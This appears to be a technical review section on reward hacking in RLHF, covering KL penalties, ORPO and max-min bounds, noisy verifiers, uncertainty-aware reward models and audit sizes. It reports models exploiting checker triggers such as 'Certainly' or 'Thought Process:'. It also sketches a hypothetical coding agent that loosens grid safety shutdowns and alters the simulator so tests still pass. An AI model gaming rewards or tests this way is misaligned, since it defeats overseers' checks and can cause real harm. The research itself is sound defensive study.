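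Shrinkage and the KL formula coincide in one special case. Suppose the action is to report a number, the base policy is the prior distribution for that number, and the score is the log-likelihood of the test result. With β = 1, the ideal policy is the posterior distribution, and its average is the shrunken estimate. A reward model's score is generally not a log-likelihood of this kind, so for a chatbot the two methods are only analogous. No quantity determines the right β for a chatbot in the way that the size of the noise determines the right shrinkage factor.

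Lower confidence bounds resemble the variance discount, but if σ doubles, a lower bound subtracts twice as much and the discount subtracts four times as much. A lower bound also corresponds to an adversary with a separate budget for each action. Spreading probability over several actions therefore gives no extra protection, and the lower-bound rule picks one. The adversary behind a KL penalty has one budget for all the actions, so the best KL-penalized policy mixes them.

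*Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that trust regions and KL anchors can share a formula while guarding against different errors. In a trust region, the KL limit keeps the policy close enough to its latest data for the estimated advantages to be reliable. In training on human feedback, those estimates may be accurate even when the reward model is wrong, and the KL penalty is meant to guard against the reward model's errors.

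## Should caution increase as feedback becomes less reliable?

Caution should increase when training can exploit errors in the feedback and the base policy is already acceptable. When the errors are random, collecting more feedback works better than a stronger pull towards the base policy, which wastes good evidence. The right amount of caution also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a measure of reliability leaves out.

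### A penalty that grows as correlation falls

Laidlaw and colleagues make the clearest argument for more caution. They measure reliability as the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the base policy's behaviour. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers has a high r. For example, if its mean squared error on those answers is a tenth of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9.

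To see what r guarantees, put both rewards into standard units by subtracting the base policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy reward = r × true reward + remainder

The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. By the chi-squared bound, a new policy can raise its average by at most √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared. The rest of the proxy's gain must come from true reward, so

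true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √chi-squared] / r

A designer who wants the largest guaranteed gain should therefore subtract σ√(1 − r²) × √chi-squared from the proxy reward, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call this method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), because it measures distance over situations as well as actions.

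Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their *max-min* method trains the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. In standard units, the guarantee becomes

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − proxy gain²)

Dividing by r gives a coefficient of √(1 − r²)/r. The table compares the two coefficients for σ = 1 and shows the gain each formula guarantees for a policy with a proxy gain of 0.4 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25.

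| r | ORPO coefficient | Max-min coefficient | ORPO guarantee | Max-min guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.95 | −0.97 | −0.26 |

ORPO's coefficient levels off at 1 because that is enough to cancel any policy's proxy gain, which in standard units cannot exceed √chi-squared. The max-min penalty leaves out the part of the policy change that raises the proxy directly. The rest of the penalty can be close to zero, so only a coefficient that grows without limit can cancel the gain as r approaches zero.

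Despite this difference, the two guarantees are positive for exactly the same policies. Rearranging either formula shows that proxy gain divided by √chi-squared must exceed √(1 − r²). The example policy has a ratio of 0.8, which is enough at r = 0.9, where the threshold is 0.44, but not at r = 0.5, where it is 0.87. When feedback is less reliable, a policy therefore needs more proxy gain per unit of distance for either guarantee to be positive.

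Even when feedback is unreliable, a small enough change to the policy can help, provided the proxy reward correlates positively with the true reward. For a single question, suppose the new policy multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + c × proxy reward, with the proxy in standard units and c positive but small enough to keep every probability positive. The proxy gain and √chi-squared both equal c, and the true gain is c × r, which is positive whenever the correlation r is positive.

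### What the experiments tested

Both teams used the same five tasks, in which the proxy differs from the true reward:

- *Traffic*: the proxy is average speed, while the true reward is higher when commutes are shorter. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on a slip road indefinitely so that highway traffic could keep moving.
- *Pandemic*: the system sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy ignores the political cost.
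- *Glucose*: the system gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- *Chatbot*: a small reward model stands in for a much larger one.
- *Gridworld*: a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy pays extra for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

Laidlaw and colleagues report these true rewards, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

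| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best chi-squared penalty | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

They tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer could not normally observe. In all four tasks other than the chatbot, the best coefficient was 0.2σ. The formula gives that value only if the correlation r is about 0.98. These results support penalizing this kind of distance, but they hardly test whether the coefficient should depend on the correlation.

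In traffic, too little caution was far worse than too much. Cutting the coefficient from 0.2σ to 0.05σ lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35, while raising it to σ gave −1.85. But in glucose, a coefficient of σ gave −113.3, well below the base policy. In theory no policy can beat the base policy at that setting, so the implementation is probably at fault. ORPO cannot calculate density ratios directly in these tasks, so it estimates them with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

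Liu and colleagues chose r without using the true reward. They trained with several values and kept the policy with the best worst-case result. The true rewards in the table come from their own runs and are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Glucose rewards are again in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | ORPO | Max-min, chosen r | Max-min, r = 0.1 | Max-min, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
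| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 (r = 0.3) | −1,428 | −1,337 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 (r = 0.7) | −18.48 | −11.05 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 (r = 0.9) | −169.3 | −48.2 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 (r = 0.4) | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 (r = 0.4) | not reported | not reported |

Max-min improved on the base policy in all five tasks, though ORPO did better in three. Max-min did better in the worst case. Its worst-case result in traffic was −268 standard units, compared with −19,600 for ORPO, and for the chatbot the figures were −0.10 and −1.84. But the base policy scores exactly 0 on this measure and every trained policy scored below it, so none was guaranteed to improve on the base policy.

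Neither paper varied the proxy's actual reliability. Liu and colleagues evaluated finished policies against reward functions with different correlations and retrained policies with different assumed values of r, but they used the same proxy throughout. The retraining results suggest that large penalties can do harm. Assuming r = 0.1 should keep a policy close to the base policy, yet it gave much worse results than the base policy in all four tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to excessive conservatism, but a policy that stayed close to the base policy would score about the same. A more likely cause is that a coefficient of 10 also multiplies every error in the estimated density ratios, so the policy learns to exploit flaws in the penalty.

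### Correlation on familiar answers can mislead

The theorem also depends on knowing r accurately. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is perfect except for one answer of average quality, which it overrates by 100. The base policy gives that answer one time in a million. The correlation r is then 0.995, and ORPO's penalty for always giving the answer is about 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is about enough to cancel the inflated score.

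But a designer who checks 10,000 ordinary answers has a 99% chance of missing the overrated one. If the designer misses it, the measured correlation will be 1 and the coefficient 0, so the trained policy may give that answer every time. If the base policy never gives an answer at all, r contains no information about that answer and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Random errors call for more samples

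When a program marks a language model's answers, it may fail a correct answer (a false negative) or pass a wrong one (a false positive). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize both error rates in one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the probability that a correct answer passes minus the probability that a wrong answer passes. If both error rates are 30%, correct answers pass 70% of the time and wrong ones 30%, so J is 0.4.

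Rad and colleagues show that if marking errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, training makes correct answers more common when J is positive and wrong answers more common when J is negative. When J is zero, training drifts. In their theory, the size of a positive J affects how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy, as long as the model sometimes finds a correct answer. When they added artificial errors to the marking of Python programs written by a model with 3 billion parameters, the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

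This seems to conflict with the case for more caution. A designer who calculates the correlation r from single marks will be far too cautious. If the base policy is right half the time and J is 0.4, a single mark has a correlation of only 0.4 with correctness, so ORPO's coefficient would be 0.92σ, which rules out most moves. The coefficient should be zero, because the average mark is 0.7 for any correct answer and 0.3 for any wrong one, and so correlates perfectly with correctness. The better remedy is to collect more marks, roughly 1/0.4² or six times as many for the same precision.

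A KL penalty makes random errors more harmful. With a caution coefficient of β, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). Suppose the base policy solves a problem 20% of the time and β is 0.2. The ideal policy then solves it 97% of the time with a perfect checker (J = 1), but only 65% of the time when J = 0.4. The errors have the same effect as raising β from 0.2 to 0.5. Raising β in response to them would lower accuracy further, while reducing it to 0.08 would restore the 97%.

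*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found a similar pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. Some models tolerate many errors. In work by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning.

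*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the highest test reward during training on programming tasks was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.899 at 15%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%. Most settings had only one run, so small differences mean little. Reporting each run's highest reward may also hide later declines.

Even when errors are random, the type of error matters as well as J. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, a model using a checker with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker.

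### Errors that training can exploit

Even rare errors in feedback can ruin training if the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly passed answers with a particular feature. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm because it offered too little advantage over solving the problem.

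Language models that grade answers often make errors of this kind. On MATH-500, one such judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, which gives J = 0.50. That would be good enough for learning if the errors were random. But a second judge wrongly accepted phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and after training with it, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With a third judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

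A stronger KL penalty can limit such an exploit, but it cannot teach the model to solve the problem. Suppose a trigger phrase always passes and the base policy uses it in one answer in 10,000. If the base policy solves a problem one time in five, correct answers remain 2,000 times as common as the trigger under the penalty, because both earn the same reward. If it solves the problem only once in a million attempts, the trigger is 100 times as common as a correct answer at any penalty strength β. On this harder problem, the optimal policy uses the trigger 1.5% of the time with β = 0.2 and 69% of the time with β = 0.1. Only a better checker would give correct answers a higher reward than the trigger.

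The error rate may also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If it accepted 80% of correct answers from both models, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. A coefficient based on J at the start of training would be badly out of date.

### When the base policy is bad

More caution is less attractive when the base policy performs poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy with a positive guarantee is near-optimal if the base policy was already near-optimal. In their traffic and glucose experiments, the best chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the base policy was much further behind, it achieved only 16%.

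Suppose half of the base chatbot's answers recommend bleach for a wool carpet, and the proxy correctly scores those answers 1 point below the rest. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy recommends bleach in 0.7% of its answers. If the retailer raises β to 2 because other parts of the ratings have become less reliable, that share rises to 38%. The retailer would do better to remove the known bad answers from the base policy before using it as an anchor.

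### Stakes and reversibility

Reliability determines how likely a mistake is, but the size of the loss from a mistake matters as much. Suppose a change to the chatbot has a 99% chance of gaining 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 200. It loses about 1 point on average. A second change, with a 70% chance of gaining 1 point and a 30% chance of losing 1, gains 0.4 on average. The retailer should reject the first change and accept the second, even though the evidence for the first is more reliable.

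If the retailer would notice the damage and reverse the change after a tenth of it had occurred, the loss would be 20 instead of 200, and the expected result would become a gain of 0.79. This applies to a fall in customer satisfaction, which can be reversed, but not to permanent damage such as a ruined carpet.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the stakes also depend on how capable the system is. Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid, with a flawed proxy that rewards fewer outages and successful simulation tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. With the same proxy, a very capable agent could cause a catastrophe by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then altering the simulator so that the tests still pass.

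Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed objective safe for such a capable system. The limit rises as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. Suppose safety requires a true reward of 0.5, a system that pursues an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, and any given outcome is achievable one time in a million. The limit is then about 2.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. A designer could supply that much, so the limit is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer, which Marklund and colleagues think is realistic. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others.

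They also prove that limiting the system can make a poor objective useful. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy combined with some strength of KL penalty improves on the starting performance. They call this Goldilocks' law. It supports moving a little on weak evidence, but the designer still has to work out which proxy to use and how strong to make the penalty.

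### Stopping early and adjusting β

Early stopping limits how far a policy moves without changing the reward function. The test for a guaranteed gain also gives a stopping rule, under which training continues only while each new step's proxy gain, divided by the distance it covers, exceeds √(1 − r²). Training therefore stops when this ratio falls to 0.44 if r = 0.9, or to 0.87 if r = 0.5. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a similar rule from a limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, but measures the angle without weighting by a base policy. If the assumed limit is correct, such a rule prevents any step from lowering the true reward. However, it may stop training well before the best policy, because it guards against the worst case that the limit allows.

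Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and its β has the same role as in a KL penalty. Randomly reversed labels make this training more cautious even if β stays the same. If 90% of people prefer one answer but 30% of labels are reversed, only 66% of the labels favour it. The score difference that training infers between the two answers then falls from 2.2 to 0.66, so the ideal policy stays closer to the base policy.

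Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for a known reversal rate e by replacing the usual loss with

[(1 − e) × loss with the given label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss with correct labels, so the correction removes the bias. But it also makes each example noisier, since the weights are 1.75 and −0.75 when e = 0.3, and so it requires more data rather than a larger β. The correction does not help if people consistently prefer a confident tone, because that error is not random.

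*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adjusts β for each batch of data. Its formula raises β when the model favours the preferred answers by an unusually wide margin, and lowers it when the margin is narrow. The margin depends on the model's own scores, so it does not directly measure label errors. If a batch contains many reversed labels and the model ranks those pairs correctly, the margin falls and the formula lowers β, which lets the model move further from the reference model. The method also filters out pairs with extreme margins, which should remove some of these errors.

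### Matching the response to the problem

| Problem | Effect of a stronger anchor | More suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors with J above zero | Lowers accuracy further | Collect more feedback, or correct for a known error rate |
| J at or below zero | Slows the damage | Stop training on this feedback and replace the checker |
| Errors that training can exploit | Limits the exploit but also slows learning | Repair the checker, and keep a strong anchor until then |
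| Rare answers that nobody has checked | Helps if the penalty is large for rare answers | Limit the density ratio or chi-squared, and check more of these answers |
| A harmful base policy | Preserves the harm | Improve the base policy before anchoring to it |
| Irreversible damage | Helps even when feedback is usually right | Limit what the system can do, and start with reversible trials |

Real feedback usually combines several of these problems, so the designer should separate out the random error before setting a coefficient. Suppose single customer ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, and the average of many ratings for the same answer has a correlation of 0.8. Averaging more ratings can remove the random error behind this difference. The remaining error is shared across ratings, such as a preference for a confident tone, so ORPO's coefficient should be 0.6σ instead of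 0.92σ.

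## How can the reliability of feedback be measured, and does using the measurement help?

A developer can estimate how reliable a reward model's scores are from how much several models disagree, how familiar an answer is, or human checks. Penalizing doubtful scores often works better than ignoring the doubt, but few experiments compare this approach with a carefully tuned KL penalty. Estimates based only on the old labels also miss any error those labels share. The best evidence comes from having people check the new policy's answers.

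### Doubt that more data would remove

Suppose 60% of people prefer "blot" to "salt". The retailer's estimate of that share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points after ten comparisons and about 1.5 points after 1,000. Researchers call this uncertainty, which shrinks with more comparisons, *epistemic uncertainty*. However many people the retailer asks, 40% will still prefer "salt", and this lasting disagreement is called *aleatoric uncertainty*.

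As long as the estimate is rough, the retailer has reason to be cautious and to collect more comparisons. Once it knows the split is 60 to 40, extra caution no longer protects it from a mistaken estimate. Penalizing every answer that divides people would mainly steer the chatbot towards uncontroversial answers.

Asking the same person twice helps separate carelessness from differences of opinion. Suppose people repeat their own choice 90% of the time. If everyone held the same views, two different people would also agree 90% of the time. If they agree only 65% of the time, the 25-point gap comes from differences between people.

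Agreement does not show that raters are right. Two raters who each independently pick the better answer 80% of the time agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. They would agree just as often if a confident tone misled them into picking the worse answer 80% of the time.

### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people actually prefer an answer. Suppose the retailer collects 1,000 new comparisons and groups them by the probability the reward model gave to its favoured answer:

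| Average predicted probability | Comparisons | How often people preferred that answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 54% | 1 point |
| 65% | 300 | 61% | 4 points |
| 75% | 200 | 67% | 8 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80% | 15 points |

The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap weighted by the number of comparisons, is 4.7 points. This average can understate the effect on training, because the largest gap is in the last row and training favours answers with large score advantages. A probability of 95% corresponds to a score difference of 2.94, while 80% corresponds to 1.39. For pairs in that row, the overconfidence has the same effect as roughly halving β in a KL penalty.

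A calibrated model can still be useless. If the order of the answers is random, a model that gives the first answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated. A calibration test also compares the model's predictions with people's choices, so a model that reproduces people's bias toward a confident tone will pass.

### Disagreement among reward models

Developers often train the reward models in an ensemble on the same comparisons, with different random seeds. If the models' scores for an answer differ widely, they lower the answer's score using one of the rules described earlier. Coste and colleagues tested this approach in 2023, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The reason, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and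 colleagues, 2025), which cites that work, is that all the models may overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

Suppose each ensemble member's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from an error that all members share. Only the other 0.2 appears as disagreement. The average of five members has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, but estimating it from their disagreement gives only 0.2/5 = 0.04. The average is therefore typically wrong by about 0.9 points, when the estimate implies about 0.2. Adding members reduces the 0.04 but not the 0.8.

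Ensemble members share errors because they learn from the same labels and often start from the same language model. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) attached ten scoring layers to a single frozen model, and the ten scores for the same answer still had an average variance above 4. Some of this variance can be harmless, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and two models whose scores differ by a constant rank every answer identically. They therefore also checked the score difference between preferred and rejected answers, and found that it varied too. But disagreement among the ten layers can't reveal a flaw in the frozen model they share.

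### How familiar is the answer?

A developer can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The last layer of the network multiplies each number in the model's internal description of an answer, called a *feature*, by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the features as sound and the weights as uncertain. Their estimate is

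uncertainty = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where e is the answer's list of features, M summarizes the features of all the labelled answers, and b sets the confidence level. A Bayesian treatment of the last layer leads to the same formula if the errors are normal.

Suppose there are only two features. A hundred labelled answers have only the first feature, and four have only the second, all at strength 1. Ignoring a small constant in M, the uncertainty is b/√100 = 0.1b for a new answer of the first kind and b/√4 = 0.5b for one of the second. If the new answer has the second feature at strength 3, the uncertainty triples to 1.5b. The formula works like a count of relevant examples, even though almost every answer is unique. But if no feature separates true advice from confident false advice, the formula will give both the same uncertainty.

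Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots against a reward model with 7 billion parameters and no KL penalty, treating the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model as the true reward. They then measured how closely each uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between proxy and true reward over the course of training:

| Source of the estimate | Correlation, dialogue | Correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|
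| Last layer of one 7-billion model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7-billion models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3-billion models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

This is a relevant test because it uses the trained policy's own outputs. However, the correlations near 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because the gap grows as training continues. The number of training steps would therefore also correlate strongly with it, and KL probably would too. The results show that the estimate rises as the reward model becomes less reliable, but not that it can be used to identify which of two answers is overrated.

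Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, detect reward hacking by measuring how unlike the base policy's answers an answer is. They train a reward model, InfoRM, to discard information that does not help predict preferences. They then compare the answer's features with those of the base policy's answers using the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 judged to be hacked stood out as outliers. The share of outliers can serve as a signal to stop training.

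Miao and colleagues also prove that penalizing this distance is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in InfoRM's feature space. The last-layer formula suggests why. If the n labelled answers came from the base policy and their features average zero, the uncertainty is b/√n times the Mahalanobis distance. Penalizing the distance then amounts to subtracting a margin for uncertainty, as a lower confidence bound does. Like the prediction error that Yu and colleagues used in best-of-N sampling, this distance can be small for a hacked answer that looks ordinary.

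### Reward models that output a distribution

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model called PURM to give each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, both learned from ordinary comparisons. Training raises the probability that PURM gives to people's actual choices. Suppose the answer people preferred has a mean 2 points higher than the other answer's. With no spread in the score difference, PURM gives their choice a probability of 88%. A standard deviation of 2 in that difference lowers the probability to 77%, so training reduces the spread. If the preferred answer's mean is instead 2 points lower, the same spread raises the probability from 12% to 23%, so training increases the spread.

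To test the estimate, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell. A measure of inconsistency should behave this way, but it means that when most labels are wrong, PURM assigns low uncertainty to rewards that are the opposite of what people want.

PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary English chat. A five-member ensemble showed no clear difference. These topics and languages are much easier to recognize as unfamiliar than a hacked answer to an ordinary English question, so the test doesn't show whether PURM's uncertainty would rise in that more important case.

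A possible flaw in PURM's penalty is that it treats an answer with an extreme score as certain, because the penalty depends on how much the answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other answers. Suppose every standard deviation is 1 and all other answers have the same mean. An answer with that mean has an overlap of 1, while an answer 4 points higher has an overlap of 0.14. With the weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues chose, the penalty falls from 10 to 1.4, which adds to the incentive to produce answers with extreme scores. In their experiments, this penalty still worked better than one based on the standard deviation alone.

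### Scoring a solution step by step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution by the chance that the final answer will be correct. To create the labels, developers often have a language model finish the solution 16 times from each step and record the share of correct answers. These labels are noisy. If the true chance is 50%, the observed share has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

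Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built BetaPRM to predict both the chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. It expresses reliability as a *concentration*, which works roughly like a count of past attempts. For a predicted chance of 75%, the standard deviation falls from 22 percentage points at a concentration of 3 to 6 at a concentration of 47. Training heavily penalizes confident predictions that do not fit the observed count.

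When BetaPRM chose among 16 solutions to visual mathematics problems, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying model. A second method used BetaPRM's uncertainty to stop generating solutions once the leading one was reliably ahead, which cut token use by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy. Replacing the learned uncertainty with a formula based only on the predicted chance lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.6 points.

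In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that BetaPRM was less well calibrated than a standard model, with an expected calibration error of 28.6 points compared with 25.7. BetaPRM still chose slightly better solutions in their tests, so an uncertainty estimate can help rank solutions even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

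They also identify an error that agreement among reward models cannot reveal. Suppose a strong language model can finish a solution correctly from a certain step 80% of the time, and a weak one 50% of the time. Labels from the strong model overrate that step by 30 percentage points for the weak model, but reward models trained on those labels can all agree on 80%.

Their method, BayesianPRM, combines several scoring layers. It gives more weight to layers that fit held-out labels well, and shifts weight towards the lower scores. The method reduced the calibration error to 18.6 points and raised accuracy at choosing among 16 solutions from 55.0% to 56.5%. Calibration may have improved more than accuracy because lowering every score by the same amount can improve calibration without changing which solution wins. On MathVision, which Qiao and colleagues treat as unlike the training data, the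 calibration error was still 21 points.

Both papers tested these models on choosing and extending solutions. Training a policy against the scores would be a harder test, because training favors outputs that the models mistakenly score highly.

### Does it beat a well-tuned fixed penalty?

Several methods use uncertainty during reinforcement learning. PURM subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each answer's score. AdvPO, by Zhang and colleagues, finds the last-layer reward-model weights within a confidence region that are worst for the policy as a whole. This is less pessimistic than lowering every score separately, because one set of weights cannot be the worst for every answer. Banerjee and Gopalan multiply each answer's part of the KL penalty by the uncertainty of its score, so changes to the probability of an answer with an uncertain score are penalized more.

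Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by

1 + λ × (disagreement among value estimates + disagreement among annotators)

with an adjustable weight on each kind of disagreement. This works for positive values but backfires for negative ones. If the divisor is 4, a value of −4 becomes −1, which makes a doubtful bad action look better.

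| Method | Measure | Result | Fixed penalty in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | Wins and losses on 100 summaries against PPO with the same reference answers | 55 wins, 39 losses | KL coefficient of 0.05 |
| PURM | Highest win rate against GPT-4o | 54.7%, against 49.1% for a standard reward model | No reported search over KL coefficients |
| Variance-aware KL | Average reward from a separate judge model | 0.22, against 0.34 for ordinary PPO | Same final KL |
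| Uncertainty-aware discounting | Visits to traps in a grid | 274, against 4,290 for ordinary learning | CQL, with 4,367 visits |

AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75 wins to 18 on summaries, but much of that gain came from the reference answers AdvPO received. When PPO also received them, AdvPO's lead shrank to 16, which is only about 1.6 standard errors.

Sun and colleagues tried three weights for PURM's penalty. A weight of zero worked about as well as a standard reward model, and a weight of 50 prevented stable learning. Their five-member ensemble did little better than one model, reaching 47.0% with the average score and 50.3% with the lowest. PURM's gain of 5.6 points is larger, but in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, a tuned KL penalty alone gave one model a bigger gain.

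Banerjee and Gopalan made the fairest comparison with a fixed penalty, because they adjusted the coefficient until both methods ended at the same KL. They trained 40 small GPT-2 policies with each method, using replies of at most ten tokens. Average reward varied less among the variance-aware policies, with a variance of 0.012 compared with 0.06 for ordinary PPO, but it was hardly higher than the base policy's 0.19. If the results are roughly normal, about 39% of variance-aware policies fall below the base policy, compared with 27% of ordinary ones. But fewer of them fail severely, with about 2% scoring below zero, compared with 8%.

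Singha's traps gave an attractive proxy reward, and three simulated annotators supplied the feedback. Ordinary learning visits such traps often enough to make them familiar, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions does little to discourage further visits. The method's advantage therefore probably comes from the annotators' disagreement. The method assumes that reward errors can be large only where uncertainty is high, which fails if the annotators make the same mistakes. Its average reward was 1.23, although reaching the goal gave 10, so it may have avoided the traps without reliably reaching the goal. The paper also has another set of results for a grid of the same size, with 10 trap visits against 141.

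### Checking the new policy's own answers

A reward model that scores well on a test set may not stay accurate when a language model is trained against it. Dai and colleagues call an answer supported if each of its tokens is possible at that point under the reward model's training data. They paired answers from throughout training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the answer from training was supported, about the same as on the test set, but only 58% when it was unsupported, compared with 50% for guessing.

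Unsupported answers became more common as training continued. If they made up half of all answers, overall accuracy would be 67%, while accuracy on the test set would still be about 76%. Fresh human checks can reveal this decline and errors that every member of an ensemble shares, but not harm that the checkers cannot see, such as damage to a carpet. The policy may also learn to influence the checks.

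Human checks are expensive. To judge their finished chatbots, Zhang and colleagues asked people only about pairs of responses that GPT-4 called a tie or judged differently when their order was reversed. Even so, they limited the evaluation to 300 prompts because of the time and cost.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose the retailer can visit customers and score what happened to their carpets. It wants to know whether the correlation between its reward model and these results is 0.5 or 0.7. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation r into

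z = ½ × log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) after n audits. The two correlations become 0.549 and 0.867, a difference of 0.318. To limit false alarms to 5% and have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the retailer needs

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.318)² ≈ 81 audits

At $50 a visit, that costs about $4,000. Comparing two measured correlations, such as those for two reward models on separate samples, takes about 159 audits for each, or $15,900 in total.

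These numbers assume that an audit measures the true result exactly. If audit scores have a correlation of only 0.8 with the true result, and their errors are independent of the reward model's, correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 will be measured as 0.4 and 0.56. The retailer then needs about 183 audits instead of 81. If auditors and the reward model both score a confident tone higher, the measured correlation will be too high, and more audits will not correct it.

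Learning that the correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.5 would lower ORPO's caution coefficient from 0.87σ to 0.71σ. But if 81 audits measured a correlation of 0.7, the 95% range would still be about 0.57 to 0.80, which corresponds to coefficients from 0.82σ to 0.60σ. Narrowing the range to about ±0.05 would take roughly 400 audits.

ORPO's formula uses the correlation over the base policy's answers. Correlation can mislead when it is measured over the new policy's answers, because most of them have high scores. If scores and true results are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth is only about 0.37, even though the reward model is no less accurate on each answer.

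The retailer should therefore measure how much the new policy's answers are overrated on average. Suppose the gap between score and true result averages zero under the base policy and has a standard deviation of 2. About 32 audits of the new policy are enough to detect an average overrating of 1 point, with the same error rates as before. Detecting rare disasters still takes far more audits.

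## Can a system estimate the reliability of its own feedback without gaming the estimate?

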